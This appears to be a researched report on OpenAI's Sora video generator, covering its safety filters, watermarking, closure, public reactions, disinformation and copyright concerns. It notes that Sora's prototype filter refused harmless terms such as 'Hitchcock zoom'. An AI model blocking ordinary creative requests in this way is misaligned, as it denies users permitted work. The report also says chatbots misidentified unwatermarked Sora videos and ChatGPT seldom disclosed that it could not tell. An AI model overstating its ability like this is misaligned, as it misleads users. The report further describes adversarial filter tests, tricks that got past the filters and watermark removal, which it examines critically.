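OpenAI soon tightened the filters and promised rights holders more control. Even then, 404 Media's *OpenAI Can’t Fix Sora’s Copyright Infringement Problem* reported that familiar tricks still produced Nintendo characters and real people's likenesses. The initial opt-out default matters more in judging the safety section, because with it OpenAI abandoned its promise rather than trying imperfectly to keep it.

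OpenAI disclosed more about violence and hate than it had in 2024. It ran thousands of adversarial prompts through a version of Sora 2 that would not refuse them, then tested the safety filters on the results. The filters stopped 95.10% of the violent material and 96.82% of the extremist or hateful material. They wrongly blocked 3% of the acceptable material in the violence category and 0.89% in the extremism and hate category. They stopped 96.04% of sexual content, or 98.40% when it involved someone's likeness. OpenAI used different tests in 2024, so the small drop from 97.59% doesn't show that the filters got worse. It still published no separate scores for celebrity likeness or copyright.

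A 5% miss rate on adversarial prompts can let through many harmful videos if a user keeps trying. 404 Media's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Floods Social Media With Videos of Women Being Strangled* found accounts on X and TikTok devoted to such clips, including one that had posted dozens since mid-October. The article doesn't establish how often the filters failed, but it shows that people could repeatedly get the kind of material OpenAI prohibited.

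OpenAI also strengthened its labelling at first. *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) said that all outputs carried a visible watermark at launch and all Sora videos had C2PA metadata. Within about a week, at least half a dozen websites offered to remove the watermark. 404 Media tried three, and each removed it within seconds. Farid called this predictable but did not think OpenAI should stop using watermarks. He worried more that another company would eventually release a similar model with no safeguards.

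Removing the watermark can keep software, as well as people, from recognizing a video as AI-generated. Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *AI Fools Itself*, made 20 Sora videos of false claims, removed the watermarks and asked three chatbots two questions about each. Grok failed to identify the videos as AI-generated in 95% of the tests, ChatGPT in 92.5% and Gemini in 78%. With the watermarks intact, the failure rates were 30% for Grok, 7.5% for ChatGPT and zero for Gemini. OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT cannot determine whether content is AI-generated, but ChatGPT disclosed this in only 2.5% of the tests.

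Specialised detectors also rely partly on the logo. *RobustSora* (Wang, Liu and Sun, 2025) tested ten models on AI videos with their watermarks erased and on real videos with fake watermarks added. For Sora 2, the changes cut accuracy by 11 to 14 percentage points, compared with 3 to 6 for two generators with less prominent marks. In a control test, the erasing process itself accounted for no more than 2 points. A visible watermark can therefore make a detector seem more accurate than it is, and a forged one can lead it to flag real footage as AI-generated.

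C2PA metadata should survive where the logo does not, but only if platforms preserve it. Washington Post reporters tested this for *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). They generated a Sora video, confirmed that it contained the metadata and uploaded it to eight platforms, all of which removed the metadata. Only YouTube told viewers that the clip was altered or synthetic, in a description they had to click to see. Google, Meta and Microsoft all sit on the steering committee of the coalition behind the standard, so ignorance of the standard is very unlikely to be the explanation.

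Results for images were somewhat better by March 2026, but still uneven. *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, from the news-industry standards body IPTC, describes a study by the publication Indicator in which Pinterest recognised OpenAI's C2PA metadata but not Google's.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI labelled every file. *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes one user's tests of Sora 2 downloads. The user found C2PA metadata only on files downloaded without the visible watermark, an option that required a $200-a-month Pro plan. The Washington Post did find metadata on its clip, so the result may depend on when or how the file was downloaded. One person's test is weak evidence of dishonesty, but anyone with an account could have repeated it.

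The programming interface is a clearer exception. The Washington Post reported that the version of Sora for software developers added neither the watermark nor the metadata. In the Sora 2 system card, OpenAI had promised both only for its own products, so this was consistent with the card but harder to reconcile with the public statement that "all Sora videos" carried the metadata. Developers could build other services on the interface, and videos from those services would have had neither label.

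By 23 March 2026, OpenAI had also softened its description of the visible mark. The September version had said that all outputs carried one, but *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) said that "many outputs" did. The newer page still said that every video had both visible and invisible signals, which is hard to reconcile with "many outputs".

### Closure and current practice

OpenAI announced Sora's closure the next day. Axios reported that Sora was using a lot of computing power when all the leading AI companies were short of it. According to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, the website and app closed on 26 April 2026, and the programming interface was due to close on 24 September, which it did.

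The closure stopped new Sora videos from being made but did not affect those already in circulation. Tracing an unlabelled one still depends on OpenAI's internal search tool. The closure notice also covers deleting users' data, so it is unclear how much the tool can still find.

OpenAI has since made provenance checks much more accessible, but for media other than video. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* introduced a public tool for checking whether an image came from its products. OpenAI now combines C2PA metadata with SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind that is more likely to survive a screenshot. It extended SynthID and the checker to some audio in July, and in October announced work on text in the European Union to comply with the EU AI Act. Developers can run the same checks in their own software. According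 to OpenAI's *Content provenance*, images get both C2PA and SynthID results, while audio gets only SynthID.

When the checker finds no signal, it does not report that the file came from elsewhere, because someone may have removed the evidence. As of December 2026, OpenAI lists images, audio files and PDFs as supported formats, but not video.

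## Public reactions from February to December 2024

For most of 2024, nearly all opinions of Sora were based on videos that OpenAI had picked. OpenAI said that Sora had generated every clip in the announcement "without modification", but outsiders could not try their own prompts or find out how many failed clips Sora had produced for each successful one. *Generated Video Gets Real(er)*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted that OpenAI had published no quantitative results and no comparisons with earlier work.

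OpenAI also restricted some of the first press coverage. It gave MIT Technology Review an early look at Sora on the condition that the magazine not ask outside experts for their opinions until the news was public. Embargoes are normal in technology journalism, but reporters can often still consult experts in confidence. Under this one, the magazine could not include independent assessments in its coverage until after the announcement.

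### The verdict of researchers

The experts who commented over the following days were impressed. Jeong Joon Park, who works on generative 3D models at the University of Michigan, had told Scientific American seven months earlier that photorealistic video from text alone was far off and would need a major technological leap. Park now said that Sora's quality "completely exceeded my expectations". Ruslan Salakhutdinov of Carnegie Mellon University, who had developed other video generation methods, was "a bit surprised".

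Neither Park nor Salakhutdinov thought OpenAI had invented much. Park called the algorithm "almost identical to existing methods", only with more data and larger models, and Salakhutdinov called it "a brute-force approach". They had little information beyond OpenAI's outline and could have missed an unpublished refinement, but OpenAI itself attributed much of Sora's ability to scale. If they were right, any company with enough data and computing power could build something similar, and OpenAI's safeguards would not apply to that company's users.

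Scientific American also found faults in the clips. In one of the best-known clips, a woman in sunglasses walks down a city street at night. Her necklace is missing in some shots, and her jacket grows longer. Farid expected such errors to become rarer and harder to spot if video generation improved as image generation had.

### Two studies of online comments

Mogavi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Sora OpenAI's Prelude*, collected 1,347 Reddit comments from 16 to 23 February. They took 602 from r/OpenAI, a forum about the company, and 745 from r/blender, a forum for users of the 3D graphics program Blender. The first author then picked out recurring themes.

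Commenters hoped for cheaper marketing videos for small businesses, faster production of game scenes, and teaching videos on subjects such as ancient Egypt. They also feared for creative jobs. A high-school student planning to study 3D modelling was "absolutely terrified" that the training would soon be worthless. Others worried about bias inherited from training images, or doubted that a studio could rely on a tool whose results depended so much on luck. The paper's abstract lists deepfakes and disinformation as the main concerns, but its findings include no quoted comments about either.

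In *Sora is Incredible and Scary*, Zhou, Choudhry and colleagues (2024) analysed 292 comments under four popular posts on X. They took 139 from OpenAI's post, which had 94.3 million views and about 9,900 comments, and 93 from a technology influencer's post of Sora videos. Another 39 came from a post comparing Sora with the image generator Midjourney. The last 21 came from a post that was not about Sora, in which an artist complained that Midjourney had copied her work.

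The finding most relevant to the safety section is that OpenAI's profit motive made commenters trust its safety claims less. One wrote that the company did not care about propaganda or fake pornography of real people as long as it made money. Others challenged the safety statements, asking who would decide what counted as misinformation and what protection OpenAI offered the artists whose work it had trained on. A minority thought the restrictions were already too strict and wanted OpenAI to block only illegal content.

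A profit motive is a good reason to ask for evidence, though it doesn't show that a promise is false. Zhou and colleagues found people who gave this reason for their distrust, but they did not measure trust, so they did not show that the profit motive reduced it in general.

Neither sample measures public opinion. People choose whether to comment, and many r/blender users make the kind of work that Sora might replace. Zhou and colleagues picked posts that had attracted a lot of attention and left out comments with little information, such as "this is great", which probably removed much of the praise. Their 139 comments from OpenAI's post are about 1.4% of the total. Neither team reported how many comments expressed each view. Mogavi and colleagues call their analysis preliminary, and Zhou and colleagues say they did not seek a generalisable account. The studies help identify what people worried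 about in the first weeks, but they can't show how common each worry was.

### Could people tell Sora from real footage?

From 1 to 4 March 2024, the polling company HarrisX tested whether more than 1,000 US adults could tell Sora videos from real footage, in a survey for a research service run by the trade publication Variety. According to HarrisX's *Sora AI Videos Easily Confused with Real Footage in Survey Test*, respondents watched four Sora clips mixed with four clips of stock footage. Most guessed wrong on five of the eight, so most must have mistaken at least one real video for AI. For Sora's drone view of the Big Sur coast, 60% thought that a human had made the video.

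A later summary, HarrisX's *Variety & Open AI*, reports that 63% of people misidentified at least five of eight "AI-generated videos as real", but the original report had only four AI-generated videos. The figure may mean that 63% got at least five of the eight clips wrong in either direction. Someone tossing a coin would do that badly with a probability of 93/256, or about 36%, so the respondents would have done worse than chance. That is possible if HarrisX happened to choose unusually convincing Sora clips and odd-looking stock footage, since the choice of clips matters a great deal when there are only eight.

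HarrisX also told respondents which clips Sora had made and asked how they felt. The answers were fairly calm, with 28% curious, 27% uncertain, 25% open-minded, 18% anxious, 18% inspired and only 2% fearful. A commentary in Fortune (2024) had described a much more frightened public. But strong majorities wanted the US government to require labels on AI-generated content.

In a smaller experiment, reported in *The influence of audiovisual elements on the realism of generative AI videos*, Sanchez-Acedo, Carbonell-Alcocer and colleagues showed 34 university students two Sora landscapes in April 2024 and showed 28 others real videos of the same places. Two-thirds of the first group thought Sora's video of Santorini was definitely or probably not real, and 91% found its lighting at least slightly unnatural. The Amalfi Coast videos were harder to judge. The most common answer was "probably real"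 for Sora's video (32%) and "probably not real" for the genuine one (36%). Each percentage represents about ten students, so the difference between them means little.

In both studies, people believed generated footage and also doubted real footage. Some commenters on X had noticed the same problem, and one complained that people were now passing off real videos as AI. The safety section offered little help with this, since its labels and detection tools were only for Sora's own videos.

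### Disinformation

HKCERT's *OpenAI collapses media reality with Sora, a photorealistic AI video generator*, an extract from an Ars Technica article, warned that every photorealistic video online could soon be entirely false. People who faked videos at the time usually had to combine AI alterations with real footage. Farid told Scientific American that he expected text-to-video models to amplify existing harms, such as political propaganda and deepfake pornography, because they need no source material. Lyu was most worried about people who scroll past a short clip without examining it.

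Many of these fears were about elections, which Murati also named as a consideration in the release. Hetzner reported that over half of the world's population was due to vote in 2024.

Irene Pasquetto, who researches misinformation at the University of Maryland, thought Sora posed no new problem in itself. Pasquetto accepted that it made short videos quicker and easier to produce, but pointed out that people could already manipulate videos in many ways. Even a real recording with a false caption, Pasquetto noted, can start a conspiracy theory. Pasquetto saw disinformation as ultimately a social problem, and warned that exaggerating Sora's dangers would add to the hype, since AI companies gain when people believe their models are powerful.

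An example in Hetzner's article supports Pasquetto's point. Months before the public could use Sora, Mark Kaye, a conservative radio host in Florida, made still AI images of Donald Trump surrounded by Black supporters and shared them with over a million Facebook followers.

Both sides agree that Sora made fakes easier to produce, but they disagree about how much that matters. It matters little if propagandists already have more false material than they can persuade people to believe, and a lot if they lacked convincing video. The US election in November could not show Sora's effect, because OpenAI had not yet released it. Farid's argument is much stronger for attacks on individuals. A propagandist can often reuse an old clip with a new caption, but a harasser who wants a sexual video of a particular person usually has to fabricate one.

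### Film and other creative work

In KSJD's *After seeing OpenAI's Sora, Tyler Perry says jobs are going to be lost* (2024), Alex Weprin of The Hollywood Reporter said that everyone in Hollywood was watching Sora very closely. Tyler Perry, a filmmaker who owns a large studio complex in Atlanta, had just paused an $800 million expansion that would have added a dozen soundstages. Mollman (2024) reported in *OpenAI's latest tool prompts TV and movie mogul to halt $800M studio expansion* that Perry blamed Sora directly and called its demonstrations shocking.

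Perry thought that filmmakers might no longer need to build sets or travel to locations. If a pilot that normally cost $15 million or $35 million could be made for a fraction of that, he expected companies to choose the cheaper option and actors, electricians, drivers and editors to lose work. He called for regulation to protect them.

The halted expansion is weaker evidence of Sora's power than the headlines suggested, because Perry had seen only the demonstrations that the public had seen. The Real Deal's *AI Halts Tyler Perry's $800M Expansion of Atlanta Studio* (2024) accepted Perry's explanation, but also noted that high interest rates and tight lending were holding up developers generally. Perry also had mixed interests, describing in TheWrap's *Tyler Perry Halts $800 Million Expansion of Atlanta Studio* how he had used AI on two recent projects to avoid hours of ageing makeup.

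Other filmmakers welcomed the same savings. In OpenAI's March showcase, the artist and musician August Kamp described a career limited by imagination "being at odds with means". Nik Kleverov, of the agency Native Foreign, suggested that budgets no longer had to dictate so much of the creative work. OpenAI chose these people, so their praise doesn't show what filmmakers in general thought.

Patrick Cederberg of shy kids, the Toronto company that made "Air Head", gave a more balanced account in fxguide's *Actually using SORA* (2024). The short film, which was part of the showcase, is about a man with a yellow balloon for a head. Cederberg called Sora "a very, very powerful tool" but said using it took a lot of manual work. The balloon changed colour between clips and sometimes grew a face, which the team had to remove. A request for a camera pan worked about six times in ten. Many clips came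 out in slow motion for no clear reason, and the team had to speed them up.

Cederberg guessed that the team generated about 300 seconds of footage for each second it used. The real ratio was probably lower, because he also spoke of "hundreds" of clips lasting 10 to 20 seconds each, for a film with about 90 seconds of footage. Even 999 clips of 20 seconds would give a ratio of only 222 to 1. Still, three people finished the film in about two weeks or less.

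Futurism criticised OpenAI for presenting the film without a disclaimer about the extra editing. OpenAI's page now has a note saying that the artists edited the videos and were free to modify Sora's output, so OpenAI may have added it later. Without the note, viewers could easily have credited Sora with work that people did by hand.

The team also encountered an early version of the prompt filter that OpenAI had promised only for a finished product. By April, the Sora prototype was already rejecting a request for an "Aronofsky type shot", after the director Darren Aronofsky, and the term "Hitchcock zoom", a common name for a camera technique.

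Perry and the filmmakers in the showcase disagreed mostly about who would benefit from Sora, not about what it could do. A studio that uses it to replace a location shoot may eliminate dozens of jobs, but no one loses work when three people make a film that would not otherwise exist. Nothing from 2024 shows which use would become more common. The early-access artist who wrote for Domus attributed the problem to the social context rather than the technology.

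### Where the training videos came from

Critics also wanted to know whose work had been used to train Sora. Scientific American reported that the technology journalist Brian Merchant had found a Sora clip of a blue bird that closely resembled a video probably in the training data. One resemblance is weak evidence of copying, but outsiders had no list of training videos with which to check whether that video had been used.

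In March 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* asked Murati whether OpenAI had used YouTube videos. "I'm actually not sure about that," Murati replied, according to Hetzner. When pressed, Murati declined to give details but said the data "was publicly available or licensed".

The next month, YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, told Bloomberg that using YouTube videos to develop Sora would be a "clear violation" of the site's terms of service. Mohan did not know whether OpenAI had done so. OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment (Confino, 2024, *OpenAI could be in a 'clear violation' of YouTube's terms of service*). YouTube had a commercial interest in the matter, since its parent company, Alphabet, was developing competing AI tools.

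Murati's answer and Mohan's warning can both be correct. A public YouTube video is "publicly available" in the ordinary sense because anyone can watch it, but YouTube's terms still forbid people to download it without permission, so the phrase doesn't show whether OpenAI had permission. Breaking a website's terms is also different from infringing copyright. Some commenters in Zhou and colleagues' study defended training as similar to how artists learn from other people's pictures, while others replied that human learning was irrelevant if the material required a licence.

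In the December system card, OpenAI described Sora's training data more fully than Murati had. It listed publicly available data, "mostly collected from industry-standard machine learning datasets and web crawls", data from partners, datasets made for its own use, and feedback from AI trainers, red-teamers and employees. The only partner it named was the stock-media business Shutterstock Pond5. OpenAI said it had filtered out the most explicit and violent material before training, but it did not name the datasets or the websites it had crawled. When Sora went on sale, it was still unclear whether the training data included YouTube videos.

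### The Italian inquiry

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, which had temporarily banned ChatGPT the year before, opened an investigation into Sora on 8 March 2024 (Garante, *Press room*). It gave OpenAI 20 days to explain how it had trained the model, what data it had collected, and whether the data included personal or sensitive information (Digital Policy Alert, *Announced Data Protection Authority investigation into OpenAI's AI model Sora*).

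Poland's data protection authority, UODO, adds in *Sztuczna inteligencja* (2024) that the Garante asked about the sources of the data and the legal basis for using it. The Garante also asked whether OpenAI properly informed both users and non-users, because someone who has never used Sora may still appear in a training video. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that the Garante made no specific accusation.

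Neither OpenAI nor the Garante appears to have published OpenAI's answers or any decision about Sora. In December, Garante (2024) announced a €15 million fine and ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign, but that case concerned ChatGPT. OpenAI had set up its European headquarters in Ireland, which made the Irish regulator its lead supervisor under EU data protection law, according to Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025). Any later decision about Sora would therefore probably fall mainly to the Irish regulator.

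OpenAI left the European Economic Area out of Sora's December launch. This postponed questions about European users' data, but people could still ask whether the training set already included data from Europeans.

### Concerns the safety section left out

OpenAI's announcement addressed most fears about what users might do with Sora through red-teaming and filters. But the intellectual-property filter applied to users' requests, not to the material OpenAI had used to train the model. The safety section did not mention where the training data came from, payment or consent for creators, personal data, or jobs. It also left out electricity use, which some commenters on X had raised.

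OpenAI could reasonably reply that filters cannot protect set builders' jobs. Its closest statement about jobs was a promise to talk to policymakers, educators and artists "to understand their concerns", which did not commit it to acting on them. Its failure to describe Sora's training data in February is harder to excuse, because it knew what it had used and could have published a description as general as the one it gave in December.
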